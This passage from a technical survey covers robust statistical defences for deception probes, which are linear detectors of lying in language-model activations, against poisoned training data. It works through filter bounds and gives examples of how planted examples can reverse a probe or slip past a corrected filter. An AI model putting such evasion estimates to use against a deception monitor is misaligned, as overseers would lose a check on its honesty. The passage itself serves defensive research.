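The filter deletes some correct examples, and the adversary may have removed others beforehand. Neither must be able to change the class average much. Diakonikolas and Kane express this requirement as a condition called stability. Let S be the original set of correct examples and μ the true average. S is (η, δ)-stable if the following two inequalities hold for every direction v of length one and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − η of S:

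$$\left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x\in S'}v\cdot(x-\mu)\right|\le\delta,\qquad \left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x\in S'}\bigl(v\cdot(x-\mu)\bigr)^2-1\right|\le\frac{\delta^2}{\eta}.$$

The two inequalities mean that after deleting any fraction η of the correct examples, in every direction the average of the rest is within δ of μ and their variance is close to 1. For a large sample from a normal distribution with variance 1, deleting the highest 5% along some direction lowers the average in that direction by about 0.11, so δ must be at least that large when η is 5%.

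Stability makes the filter's stopping rule trustworthy. Let D be the distance between the average of the planted examples and the average of the correct examples that remain. Along the line that joins these two averages, the variance of the whole set is at least

$$(1-\eta)\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{\eta}\right)+\eta(1-\eta)D^2 .$$

If the filter stops because no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, then D is at most of order δ/η + √(λ/η). Any planted examples still in the data move the average by ηD, so the total error is at most of order δ + √(ηλ).

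A small group of correct examples that differs sharply from the rest can spoil stability. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues saw this effect in genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. The two main directions of variation roughly reproduce the map of Europe, but added noise destroyed the resemblance. Their filter largely restored it, while discarding distant points did not. But the filter also removed some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey, apparently because the dataset contained so few (only four from Turkey). A filter would probably treat a few unusual but real lies the same way, and the probe might then miss the kind of lie the researchers most needed it to learn.

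### Guarantees and lower bounds

The filter's accuracy depends on the tails of the correct examples. The table gives the two standard guarantees, omitting constant factors and some logarithms. The last column sets d = 4,096, η = 5% and the constants to 1.

| Correct examples in the class | Error of the estimated average | Examples needed | For d = 4,096 and η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, or with tails at least as light, and with known covariance | η√log(1/η) | d/η² | 1.6 million |
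| Variance at most σ² in every direction, otherwise unknown | σ√η | (d/η) log d | 680,000 |

The first row assumes data rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction. Other guarantees fall between the two. If the covariance is known and the correct examples have bounded k-th moments, the error is of order η^(1−1/k), which is η^(3/4) for k = 4.

The required numbers of examples are large because chance error must shrink to the size of the error from contamination. The average of n correct examples has a chance error of about √(d/n), which falls to η only when n reaches d/η². Fewer examples suffice if activations vary mainly along a few directions. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, replace d with the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. Even so, deception probes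 usually have only a few hundred examples per class, so chance error may be larger than any of the errors in the table.

The early theorems about the filter, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, also guarantee its error bound only with probability 90%. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) proved in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that a large part of the correct examples is stable except with exponentially small probability, even if one assumes only a finite covariance. Iterative filtering is therefore much more reliable than the earlier analyses had shown.

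Collecting more data cannot remove the remaining error. If two normal distributions have averages about η apart, an adversary can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical. Nobody can then tell which average is the true one, so no estimator can guarantee an error below order η. This holds even under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add examples.

The unavoidable error is larger when the tails are heavier. Suppose a fraction η = 0.05 of the correct deceptive examples form a group about 1/√η ≈ 4.5 units from the rest. They add about 1 to the variance in that direction, which a bound on the variance can allow, and they move the class average by about √η ≈ 0.22. If an adversary replaces this group with examples like the rest, an estimator can't tell whether the group ever existed. An error of order √η is therefore unavoidable, and the second row of the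 table is the best possible up to a constant.

The error in the first row is also the best possible for the whole family of distributions with such light tails. For exactly normal data, the lower bound is η, which is smaller than the filter's η√log(1/η). *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is of order η. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, this works if the adversary only adds examples. If the adversary can also remove correct ones, improving on η√log(1/η) would take more than polynomial time for any statistical query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through approximate averages. At η = 5%, the extra factor of √log(1/η) is only 1.7.

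Whether one knows the covariance matters much more. Nobody knows the true covariance of a model's activations on honest or deceptive responses. Estimating the covariance of normal data robustly takes about d²/η² examples by the theorem of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, or 6.7 billion in this example. (The covariance-corrected probe, Σ⁻¹Δ, would also need such an estimate.)

Oliveira and colleagues explain that when the covariance is unknown and arbitrary, filtering and reweighting achieve only an error of order √η, even if the tails are light. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that no efficient method can do better with fewer than about d² examples (17 million here). The realistic guarantee for deception probes is therefore √η, and the better rate for normal data is mostly of theoretical interest.

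### The limit of one half and the rates that algorithms tolerate

No method can estimate a class average reliably once half of the class is planted. If half of the activations cluster around one point and half around another, the data contain nothing to show which half is real. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, calculated how well the best possible estimator does just below this limit. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, its squared error is of the order of the larger of

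$$\frac{d}{n(1-2\eta)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta^2\log\frac{e}{1-2\eta}.$$

The first term means that 1,000 examples with 45% contamination are worth only about as much as 100 correct ones. The second term is the error that remains with unlimited data, and it grows slowly as contamination increases. With constants set to 1, it is 0.82 at 45% contamination and 1.34 at 49.9%. These figures describe what an estimator can achieve with no limit on computing time.

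The filter can also work at any rate below one half, as Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, proved. Their version lowers the weights of high-scoring examples and stops when the top eigenvalue falls to 2(1 − η)/(1 − 2η)² times σ², or 2.35σ² at η = 5%. Here σ² is the largest variance of the correct examples in any direction. The distance between the filter's estimate and the average of the correct examples is then at most

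$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}}+\sigma\frac{\sqrt{2\eta}}{1-2\eta}.$$

This bound is more useful than most because it includes the constants. It is 0.58σ at 5% contamination, 1.55σ at 20% and 5.3σ at 40%, so the guarantee becomes weak long before the filter's breakdown point of one half.

The proof also requires the filter to start with equal weights on all examples. Zhu and colleagues show that an algorithm started from arbitrary weights can get stuck at a very bad solution once η reaches one third. Oliveira and colleagues prove guarantees for four related methods, but only when the fraction trimmed is below one third, and that fraction must slightly exceed η.

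Their simulations suggest that this limit applies to the methods themselves, not only to the proof. They drew 500 points from a normal distribution in 5 or 10 dimensions and moved some of them to a single spot three units from the true average. With up to 30% contamination, all four methods came close to the average of the remaining correct points, but they broke down between 30% and 40%. At 45% and above, the methods still reduced the top eigenvalue, even below that of the correct points, but returned the wrong average. A tight cluster has almost no variance, so keeping it and giving less weight to correct points can also lower the top eigenvalue.

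*Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector* (Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan, 2022) lists a breakdown point of 28% for an earlier reweighting method and introduces an estimator that reaches 50%. The new estimator first discards clear outliers, then uses the ordinary average in directions with small variance and repeats the procedure on the remaining directions. It needs only an upper bound on η, but it also requires at least an approximate covariance matrix, and its error guarantee includes an extra logarithm of the dimension.

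Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues report that the original filter tolerated only a very small contamination rate, in theory and in practice. A direct implementation often removed no outliers. They improved it by measuring distances along v from the median instead of the average, and by adjusting the removal rule until it deleted between η/2 and 3η/2 of the examples. The adjustment requires a rough estimate of η, which someone who suspects planted data may not have.

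With these changes, they tested the filter at 10% contamination in 100 to 400 dimensions. Its error was almost as low as that from averaging only the correct examples, while the errors of the plain average, distance pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. This is good evidence that the method works when data are plentiful. But the experiments used 1,000 examples per dimension, and deception probes are often trained on fewer than one example per dimension.

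### From two averages to a probe

Suppose each estimated class average lies within δ of the true one. The estimated difference then lies within 2δ of Δ, since the two errors can at worst add up. Picture a ball of radius 2δ around the tip of Δ. The direction inside the ball that deviates most from Δ just touches its surface, which gives a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse ‖Δ‖ and opposite side 2δ. The angle θ between the estimated probe and the true one therefore satisfies

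$$\sin\theta\le\frac{2\delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

This holds only if 2δ is smaller than ‖Δ‖. Otherwise the ball contains the origin, and the probe could point in any direction.

Take η = 5% in each class, ‖Δ‖ = 3 and d = 4,096, with variance 1 in every direction and enough data to ignore chance error. The plain average, even after discarding distant examples, has δ = η√d = 3.2. Since 2δ = 6.4 exceeds ‖Δ‖, there is no bound on the angle, and the planted examples can reverse the probe. If they pull each class's average towards the other class by 3.2, the difference along Δ goes from 3 to −3.4, and the probe ranks honest responses above deceptive ones.

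The filter does far better. With the guarantee for normal data and known covariance, δ is 0.05 × √log 20 = 0.087, and the probe's angular error is at most 3.3°. With the guarantee for bounded covariance, δ is √0.05 = 0.22 and the error is at most 8.6°. Both calculations assume the unknown constants are 1, which is optimistic. Zhu and colleagues proved a bound with explicit constants, which gives δ = 0.58 and an error of at most 23°.

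| Contamination in each class (η) | Plain average: δ = η√d | Largest angle | Filter: δ from the explicit bound | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 25° | 0.24 | 9° |
| 5% | 3.2 | no bound | 0.58 | 23° |
| 10% | 6.4 | no bound | 0.89 | 37° |
| 15% | 9.6 | no bound | 1.20 | 53° |
| 20% | 12.8 | no bound | 1.55 | no bound |

The guarantee for the filtered probe holds only up to a contamination rate of about 19%, far below the breakdown point of one half. At 20% contamination, the filter's error is still bounded, but the bound is too large compared with the distance between the classes. The limit therefore depends on how large ‖Δ‖ is relative to σ. If σ were 2 instead of 1, with ‖Δ‖ still 3, the limit would be below 8%. Activations that vary strongly in even one direction would lower the limit in this way, because σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction.

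An error of 23° does only moderate harm if both classes follow normal distributions with variance 1 in every direction. With ‖Δ‖ = 3, a perfectly aligned probe has a recall of 75% at 1% false positives, compared with 67% at an angle of 23° and 53% at 37°. These figures assume that the threshold is correct for the tilted probe. When the variance differs between directions, the same angle can do much more harm, because the probe may tilt towards a noisier direction.

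## Planted examples: robust learning of the dividing boundary

Logistic regression uses more than the two class averages, so robust averages alone don't protect it from planted examples. Theorists studying such classifiers usually measure success by the error rate, not the direction. They choose a target error ε, the share of correct examples that the finished probe may misclassify, and look for the highest contamination rate η at which an algorithm can still reach it. From here on, η is again the rate in the whole training set, not in one class.

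### The Kearns–Li limit

With no assumption about the data, a target error of 1% becomes unreachable when about 1% of the examples are malicious. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a paper first presented in 1988, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if

$$\eta\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same training data but require different classifiers. Suppose 1% of the correct examples are half-truths, all with the same activation. Half-truths are deceptive in the first world and honest in the second, and everything else is the same. A training set contains 10,000 correct examples and 100 malicious ones. In the first world, the correct examples include 100 half-truths labelled "deceptive", and the adversary adds 100 labelled "honest". In the second world, the labels are swapped. Either way,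 the learner receives 100 half-truths with each label. Whichever label the probe gives to half-truths, it is wrong about all of them in one of the two worlds, so its error there is 1%.

In general, correct examples of the disputed kind make up (1 − η)ε of the data, and the adversary needs an equal share η of wrongly labelled ones, so the limit is η = (1 − η)ε. More data or computing time doesn't help, because the two datasets are the same.

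Just below the limit, learning is possible but requires many examples. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (1999) shows that a learner needs on the order of ε/D² + d/D examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the gap between η and the limit. For a linear probe with d = 4,096, ε = 1% and η = 0.5%, that is about 840,000 examples if the constants are 1.

Nasty noise roughly halves the tolerable rate. A nasty adversary can swap a correctly labelled half-truth for a wrongly labelled one, which both removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. If half-truths make up 2η of the data, replacing half of them with wrongly labelled copies leaves equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. For probes that always give the same answer to the same input, the best achievable error is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, according to Blanc and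 colleagues. Guessing at random on disputed examples can lower the worst-case error, though few people would want an alarm that does this.

### What efficient algorithms can do without assumptions

Blanc and colleagues note that a brute-force search for the classifier that agrees with the most labels achieves an error of order η under both kinds of noise. For linear probes, this search takes time exponential in d. Efficient algorithms have much weaker guarantees. Kearns and Li's tolerates a rate of only about ε/d, according to *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025). For ε = 1% and d = 4,096, that is one planted example in 410,000. At that rate, a batch of about d/ε examples, roughly enough to learn a linear boundary, often contains no planted examples, so a learner can fit many batches separately and keep the classifier that disagrees least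 with the data.

Part of this gap may be unavoidable. Kearns and Li studied rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have particular values. They proved that learning such rules efficiently at close to the highest tolerable noise rate is at least as hard as improving the known approximations for set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element.

Linear boundaries are hard to learn even if the adversary changes only the labels. Shen cites hardness results from 1992 to 2016 for doing even slightly better than chance in this setting without assumptions about the data. A linear boundary that fits nearly all of the labels may exist, but finding a useful one can still take too long. Massart noise is easier to handle because each label remains more likely to be right than wrong, whereas an adversary can flip every label in a region.

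A margin helps somewhat. If the correct examples have a margin γ, which the Perspectron also requires, an algorithm that Long and Servedio published in 2011 tolerates planted examples at a rate of about εγ√log(1/γ). They also showed that minimising a convex loss, as logistic regression does, cannot tolerate a rate above order εγ, which is about 0.1% for ε = 1% and γ = 0.1.

### Localisation for log-concave data

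Assumptions about the distribution help much more. Awasthi, Balcan and Long found an efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at a rate proportional to ε, which matches the Kearns–Li limit up to a constant. The algorithm requires the labels to follow a linear boundary through the origin exactly, and the correct activations to have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and a log-concave density. The logarithm of such a density curves downwards everywhere, so the density has a single peak and light tails, as in normal and logistic distributions.

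Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, describes the algorithm as a series of about log(1/ε) phases. Each phase starts with the current direction w and improves it as follows:

1. Draw new examples and keep only those in a band around the current boundary, where |w·x| ≤ b.
2. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, removing only a limited share of the total weight. For every direction v close to w, the weighted average of (v·x)² must be at most a constant times b².
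3. Find the direction close to w that minimises the weighted hinge loss.
4. Halve b and start the next phase.

The band works because two boundaries at a small angle to each other differ mostly in how they classify nearby examples. If the current boundary is nearly right, the algorithm can halve the boundary's error by learning to classify the examples in the band with only moderate accuracy. The weights limit how strongly planted examples can pull the boundary in one direction, much as the spectral filter limits their pull on an average.

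The width of the last band determines how many planted examples the algorithm can tolerate. For log-concave data, a band's share of the correct examples is proportional to its width, and the last band has a width of about ε. The adversary can put all the planted examples in that band, so they remain a small minority there only if η is a small fraction of ε.

The previous algorithm for log-concave data tolerated a much lower rate, about ε³/log²(d/ε) according to Shen. With ε = 1%, d = 4,096 and a constant of 1, that is six planted examples in a billion. Shen's own contribution was to reduce the number of examples needed from order d³ to order d/ε, ignoring logarithms, or about 410,000 with the same values. The algorithm needs labels only for examples inside the bands, so it uses on the order of d labels. This could matter for deception data, where a reliable label costs much more than another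 transcript. Shen also extended the guarantee to nasty noise, provided the learner can request a new dataset in each phase.

However, the assumptions fit deception probes badly. If honest and deceptive activations form two equally common normal classes with variance 1, the combined density has two peaks, and so is not log-concave, once the averages are more than two standard deviations apart. At a distance of 3, as in the earlier examples, the classes also overlap enough that the best linear boundary misclassifies 6.7% of the correct examples. The theorem does not allow for these errors unless the target ε is well above 6.7%.

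### Tolerating a constant rate

Shen's 2025 algorithm tolerates a malicious rate that doesn't shrink with the target error. It assumes a margin γ and requires the correct activations to come from at most 64 equally common clusters, each with a log-concave distribution. Each cluster's standard deviation can be at most 1/√d in any direction, and its centre can be at most 2γ from the origin.

The algorithm first deletes activations that are much longer than correct ones could plausibly be. It then looks for weights qᵢ that satisfy

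$$0\le q_i\le1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\ge(1-\xi)n,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i(v\cdot x_i)^2\le\bar\sigma^2$$

for every direction v of length one. Here ξ is an upper bound on the share of planted examples, and σ̄² is twice 1/d plus the square of the largest allowed distance of a centre from the origin. Because the conditions are linear in the weights, an algorithm can find suitable weights in polynomial time. Finally, it minimises the weighted hinge loss over all w of length at most 1/γ.

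To see why this works, suppose the fitted w misclassifies some response. Shen considers the correct examples whose score times label is nearly the same as that response's. These examples form a thin slab perpendicular to w, called a pancake. Each has a positive hinge loss and pulls w towards the true boundary with a strength of at least γ. The pulls must balance at the minimum of the loss, so the planted examples would have to pull equally hard in the other direction.

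Without weights, they could do so easily. Planted activations of length one that all point the same way have a total pull of ηn, so the ordinary hinge loss is safe only if η is at most of order γ. With the weights, their total pull is at most σ̄√ξ n. The conditions on the clusters keep σ̄ proportional to γ, so γ cancels from the comparison. Whether the planted examples' pull can exceed that of the correct examples then depends on ξ and on how many correct examples the pancake contains, but not on ε or d.

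This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li, because their adversary relies on a rare kind of example that it can outnumber. Under Shen's conditions, each cluster contains at least 1/64 of the correct examples, and the pancakes of nearly all correct examples each contain at least 1/256. An adversary who controls far less than that cannot outweigh them, however small ε is. But the assumption also rules out the hardest case in practice, a distinctive type of lie that makes up less than 1/64 of the data, because it can't have its own cluster.

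The theorem is important because it shows that tolerance needn't shrink with ε, but its constants are too extreme to provide a usable guarantee for a probe. The proven rate is 2⁻³², or about one planted example in 4.3 billion. For d = 4,096, a target error of 1% and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem requires about 80 trillion examples. The margin must be at least 16 log(2/ε)/√d, which for ε = 1% is 85 times the largest standard deviation allowed within a cluster. In the earlier example of two normal classes, the averages were only 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, but notes that the approach cannot get close to a rate of one half.

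### Nasty noise

The methods for log-concave data assume that a thin band around the boundary contains few examples. This assumption can fail badly for discrete data. Suppose each of d features is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Half of all possible examples then lie exactly on the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 0, so even an arbitrarily thin band around it contains half of the data.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) solves this case under nasty noise. The algorithm first identifies the features with the most influence on the label. It then fits one kind of boundary using only those features and another using all the features, and keeps whichever works better. If none of the remaining features dominates, their combined effect is close to normally distributed, so thin bands again contain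 few examples.

Earlier algorithms for the same data took much longer, even when the adversary could change only labels. One that comes within ε of the best possible error takes time on the order of d^(1/ε²), or about d¹⁰⁰ for ε = 10%. The new algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, but its guaranteed error is a small power of η, plus ε. For adversarial labels, the proof gives a power of 1/25. At η = 1%, the first term is then 83% before constants, which is worse than guessing. The algorithm settles a long-standing question about running time, but it offers no useful protection at realistic contamination rates. The result also assumes binary, uniformly distributed data, and activations are neither.

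Blanc and colleagues showed that, even for one fixed distribution, a guarantee against malicious noise carries over to nasty noise at just under half the rate if the algorithm ignores contradictory examples. Adding the same activation twice, once with each label, doesn't change such an algorithm's output. A malicious adversary can therefore imitate a nasty one by adding one example to cancel a correct example and another to replace it. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the factor of two is unavoidable.

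When the classes are the same size, contradictory examples cancel out of the difference-of-means probe, because one copy is subtracted from the other. In logistic regression, a contradictory pair pulls its score t towards zero, because the pair's total loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) + log(1 + eᵗ), is smallest at t = 0. This general result therefore does not cover logistic regression.

### Robust gradients

Two general-purpose methods keep logistic regression but make its fitting procedure robust. Both use the fact that a training example influences w only through its gradient, which for logistic regression is

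$$g_i(w)=-\frac{y_i\,x_i}{1+e^{\,y_i(w\cdot x_i+c)}} .$$

Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small step against the average gradient. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) replaces this average with a robust estimate at every step. The estimator, like that of Bateni and colleagues, takes the ordinary average only in directions with little variance.

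Their theorem for logistic regression covers Huber contamination up to an unspecified constant rate. With unlimited data, the distance between the fitted and true w is of order √(η log d), or 0.64 for η = 5% and d = 4,096 if the constant is 1. The true labels must follow a logistic model, and the activations must have bounded eighth moments, which rules out very heavy tails. The search for w must stay within a bounded region, because the logistic loss becomes too flat when w is very long. The proof uses new examples at every step, and their number must be much larger than ηd², which is 840,000 here.

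In a simulation, Prasad and colleagues planted examples with flipped labels and greatly enlarged features. As the dimension grew, the error of ordinary logistic regression approached 100%, while the robust version's error rose only in proportion to η. But a simple check of the length of each feature vector would have caught these outliers, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtler ones.

Sample size is a more basic obstacle. According to *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (Liu, Li and Caramanis, 2019), methods that robustly estimate the full gradient need at least on the order of d examples. The paper's alternative needs fewer examples if only k entries of the true w are nonzero, but it tolerates a contamination rate of only about 1/(√k log(nd)). For k = 100, n = 1,000 and d = 4,096, that rate is 0.7% if the constant factor is 1.

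### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies the spectral filter less often. It fits the classifier in the usual way, runs one round of the filter on the examples' gradients at the fitted w, and refits the classifier without the examples the filter removed. It repeats this until the filter removes no more examples.

If the correct gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction at every w, Sever finds a point where the true average gradient is at most of order σ√η. This bound doesn't depend on d. For logistic regression, the theorem assumes that activations have a bounded second moment in every direction and that few of them lie near any one hyperplane. With about (d/η) log(d/η) examples, the average loss then exceeds the best possible by at most order

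$$\eta^{1/4}\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)} .$$

Because of the fourth root, the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless η is well below 1%. With a constant of 1, the bound is 0.82 at η = 5% and 0.68 at 1%. A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

Sever did much better in experiments. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss on 4,137 emails, each with 5,116 features, to separate spam from ordinary mail. Its error was 3% on clean data. When they added planted examples equal to 1% of the data, the worst error was 7.3% with Sever, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for six simpler defences. When they increased the planted examples to 3%, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. In six of 48 tests, some planted examples had zero gradient at first because the classifier labelled them correctly, and Sever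 could detect them only after removing others. A third round of filtering reduced the error in all six tests to at most 7.4%.

These results are encouraging because the dataset had fewer examples than features, as many deception datasets do. But the researchers used the number of examples they had planted to decide how many to remove, and they chose the regularisation strength on clean data. They worry most that gradients in real data often vary strongly in a few directions for reasons unrelated to contamination, which makes σ large and the guarantee weak.

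### Certificates for cleaned data

A researcher with a trusted dataset can calculate how much planted examples could damage a particular probe, instead of relying on a general theorem. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a defender who discards every example outside a permitted set F and then minimises a convex loss ℓ. If planted examples number η times the clean ones, the worst-case loss is approximately at most

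$$\min_w\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w\cdot x_i,y_i)+\eta\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(w\cdot x,y)\right],$$

where the sum covers the clean examples. The second term is the largest loss that planted examples could add while staying within F. The bound is only approximate because it assumes that the clean training data represent future data well and that discarding clean outliers hardly changes the classifier. It also requires clean data to compute, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not for certifying a deployed classifier.

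They tested a rule that removes examples too far from their class centre, either in total distance or along the line between the two centres. When the rule used the true centres, it protected two image datasets well. With planted examples equal to 30% of the clean data, no contamination they tried raised the error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. One of these datasets resembles probe training data because it consists of 2,048-dimensional vectors that a neural network produced from 1,800 images of dogs and fish. The rule failed on film reviews with 89,527 word features, where planted examples equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The classes in that dataset are poorly separated, and its many irrelevant features allow a wide range of harmful examples to pass the rule.

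In practice, a defender has to estimate the centres from contaminated data. At 30% contamination, planted examples shifted the estimated centres and so distorted the rule, and the error rose to 40% on the images of digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. The certificates still held at 5% contamination or less. Robust estimates of the class averages are an obvious remedy, but their guarantees require far more examples than the dog and fish data contain.

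The table compares the methods, omitting constants and some logarithms. "Polynomial" means polynomial in d and 1/ε or 1/η.

| Method | Noise model | Main assumptions | Tolerated rate or guaranteed error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any learner, by the Kearns–Li limit | Malicious | None | η below ε/(1 + ε) | Unlimited |
| Efficient algorithm of Kearns and Li | Malicious | Exact linear boundary | η up to about ε/d | Polynomial |
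| Long and Servedio's margin algorithm | Malicious | Margin γ | η up to about εγ√log(1/γ) | Polynomial |
| Localisation | Malicious, or nasty with new data in each phase | Log-concave data with mean zero and variance 1 | η up to order ε | Polynomial |
| Ordinary hinge loss | Malicious | Large margin, log-concave clusters | η up to order γ | Polynomial |
| Weighted hinge loss of Shen | Malicious | Large margin, at most 64 log-concave clusters | η up to 2⁻³² for any ε that the margin allows | Polynomial |
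| Hypercube algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Nasty | Independent, uniform ±1 features | Error of a small power of η, plus ε | Polynomial |
| Robust gradient descent | Huber | Logistic model, bounded eighth moments, bounded w | Distance from the true w of order √(η log d), for η below an unspecified constant | Polynomial, with a robust average at every step |
| Sever | Nasty | Bounded second moments, few activations near any hyperplane | Excess loss of order η^(1/4)√log(1/η) | Polynomial, usually a few refits |
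| Certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues | Added examples only | Clean data, convex loss | Calculated for each dataset | Efficient for simple removal rules with fixed centres |

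## Robust estimators with fewer examples than dimensions

The guarantees for robust averages require many more examples than dimensions, but most deception datasets have fewer examples than dimensions. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tested the main estimators under these conditions. The standard spectral filter did far worse than a plain average. A small correction fixed the filter on simulated data, but the corrected version failed on vectors from real language models.

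### Why the standard filter discards correct data

For data with variance 1 in every direction, the standard filter removes examples until the largest measured variance (the top eigenvalue) is below 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), where τ is the contamination rate the user assumes. With τ = 10%, this limit is about 1.7.

Suppose a class contains 800 activations with d = 4,096, all of them correct. Their measured variances must add up to about 4,096, but 800 points can vary in at most 799 directions around their own average. The measured variance in those directions therefore averages about 5.1, although the true variance is 1. The top eigenvalue is higher still. For normal data it is close to

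$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2=\left(1+\sqrt{4096/800}\right)^2\approx 10.6 .$$

The top eigenvalue of clean data is 10.6, far above the standard limit of 1.7, so the filter deletes correct examples. Deleting them makes the problem worse, because the eigenvalue rises as the number of examples falls, reaching about 17.6 for 400 examples. Clean data would pass the limit only if the class had about 45,000 examples.

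Anderson and Phillips replaced the limit with

$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\right)^2$$

and set t to 10. The term √(d/n) accounts for the shortage of examples and vanishes when n is much larger than d. The last term allows for chance variation. They proved that clean normal data almost never exceed this limit if d is at most 16 times n. For d = 4,096 and n = 800, the new limit is 13.1.

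### Results on simulated data

In most of their simulations, Anderson and Phillips used 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% of the points planted, and measured how far each estimate was from the true average. In their main test, they placed the planted points in a tight cluster √d away from the true average, the same distance as the correct points.

Besides the filter, they tested quantum entropy scoring, which gives example i the score

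$$s_i=(x_i-\hat\mu)^{\top}U(x_i-\hat\mu),\qquad U=\frac{e^{\alpha\hat\Sigma}}{\operatorname{tr}\,e^{\alpha\hat\Sigma}},$$

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the measured average and covariance matrix. With α = 0, the score is proportional to the ordinary squared distance from the average. With a very large α, only the top eigenvector counts, as in the filter. Anderson and Phillips used α = 4, so the score combines several directions with high variance.

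They also tested three methods that weight the examples. Projected gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the top eigenvalue. A semidefinite program keeps as much total weight as possible while holding the top eigenvalue below a limit. Recursive halving takes a weighted average in the half of the directions with the least variance, then repeats this on the other half.

| Estimator (d = 500, 10% planted) | Error with 500 points | Error with 200 points | Seconds for 500 points |
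|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
| Standard filter | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 |
| Corrected filter | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, standard limit | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected limit | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
| Recursive halving | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| Semidefinite program, standard limit | 1.62 | 5.62 | 1,077 |
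| Semidefinite program, corrected limit | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

The corrected methods are about as accurate as they could be. The average of k correct points has an error of about √(500/k), which is 1.05 for the 450 correct points among 500 and 1.67 for the 180 among 200. The standard versions of the filter and quantum entropy scoring failed because they kept deleting points until only a few remained, and by the same formula a single point has an error of about 22.

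Simpler methods mostly failed to remove the cluster. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and trimming each coordinate all did much worse than the corrected filter, even with plenty of data. But the median of means did nearly as well as the corrected filter at moderate contamination rates. This method splits the data into ten groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the ten averages.

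Anderson and Phillips also simulated an adversary who only removes correct points, choosing those furthest out in one direction. The best estimators then only matched the plain average of the remaining points, because filtering cannot restore missing data. The damage is limited, since removing the top 10% of normal data along a direction moves the average by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

### What the corrected filter can miss

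Raising the limit stops the filter from deleting correct data, but it also lets more planted data through. In the earlier class of 800 activations, 10% might be planted, with the same spread as the correct ones but shifted by 5 standard deviations in one direction. They would add 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 2.25 to the variance in that direction, raising it from 1 to 3.25. Chance alone produces a top eigenvalue of 10.6, so the filter would miss the planted cluster, which would move the class average by 0.5 standard deviations.

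A stricter limit wouldn't help. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the extra variance must exceed √(d/n), here 2.26, before it raises the top eigenvalue above the level that chance produces. For the top eigenvalue to exceed the corrected limit of 13.1, the extra variance must be about 6.1, so a cluster just over 8 standard deviations away can still go undetected and move the average by 0.8. Anderson and Phillips's good results don't cover this case, because most of their planted clusters were about 22 standard deviations away.

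An adversary's shift of 0.5 in the class average can do harm even though the average's chance error is larger, with a length of about 2.3. The chance error spreads over 4,096 dimensions and amounts to only about 0.035 along any direction chosen in advance, so the shift is 14 times as large along the direction the adversary chose. Suppose that direction represents fiction and is perpendicular to Δ, which has length 3. If the adversary shifts the deceptive average by 0.5 along it, an honest story 5 units out in that direction scores more than a quarter of the way from the honest average to the deceptive one.

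The cluster would be detectable with enough data. The theorem for normal data with known covariance requires about d/η² examples. Here that is 410,000, roughly 500 times the 800 available.

### Results on language-model embeddings

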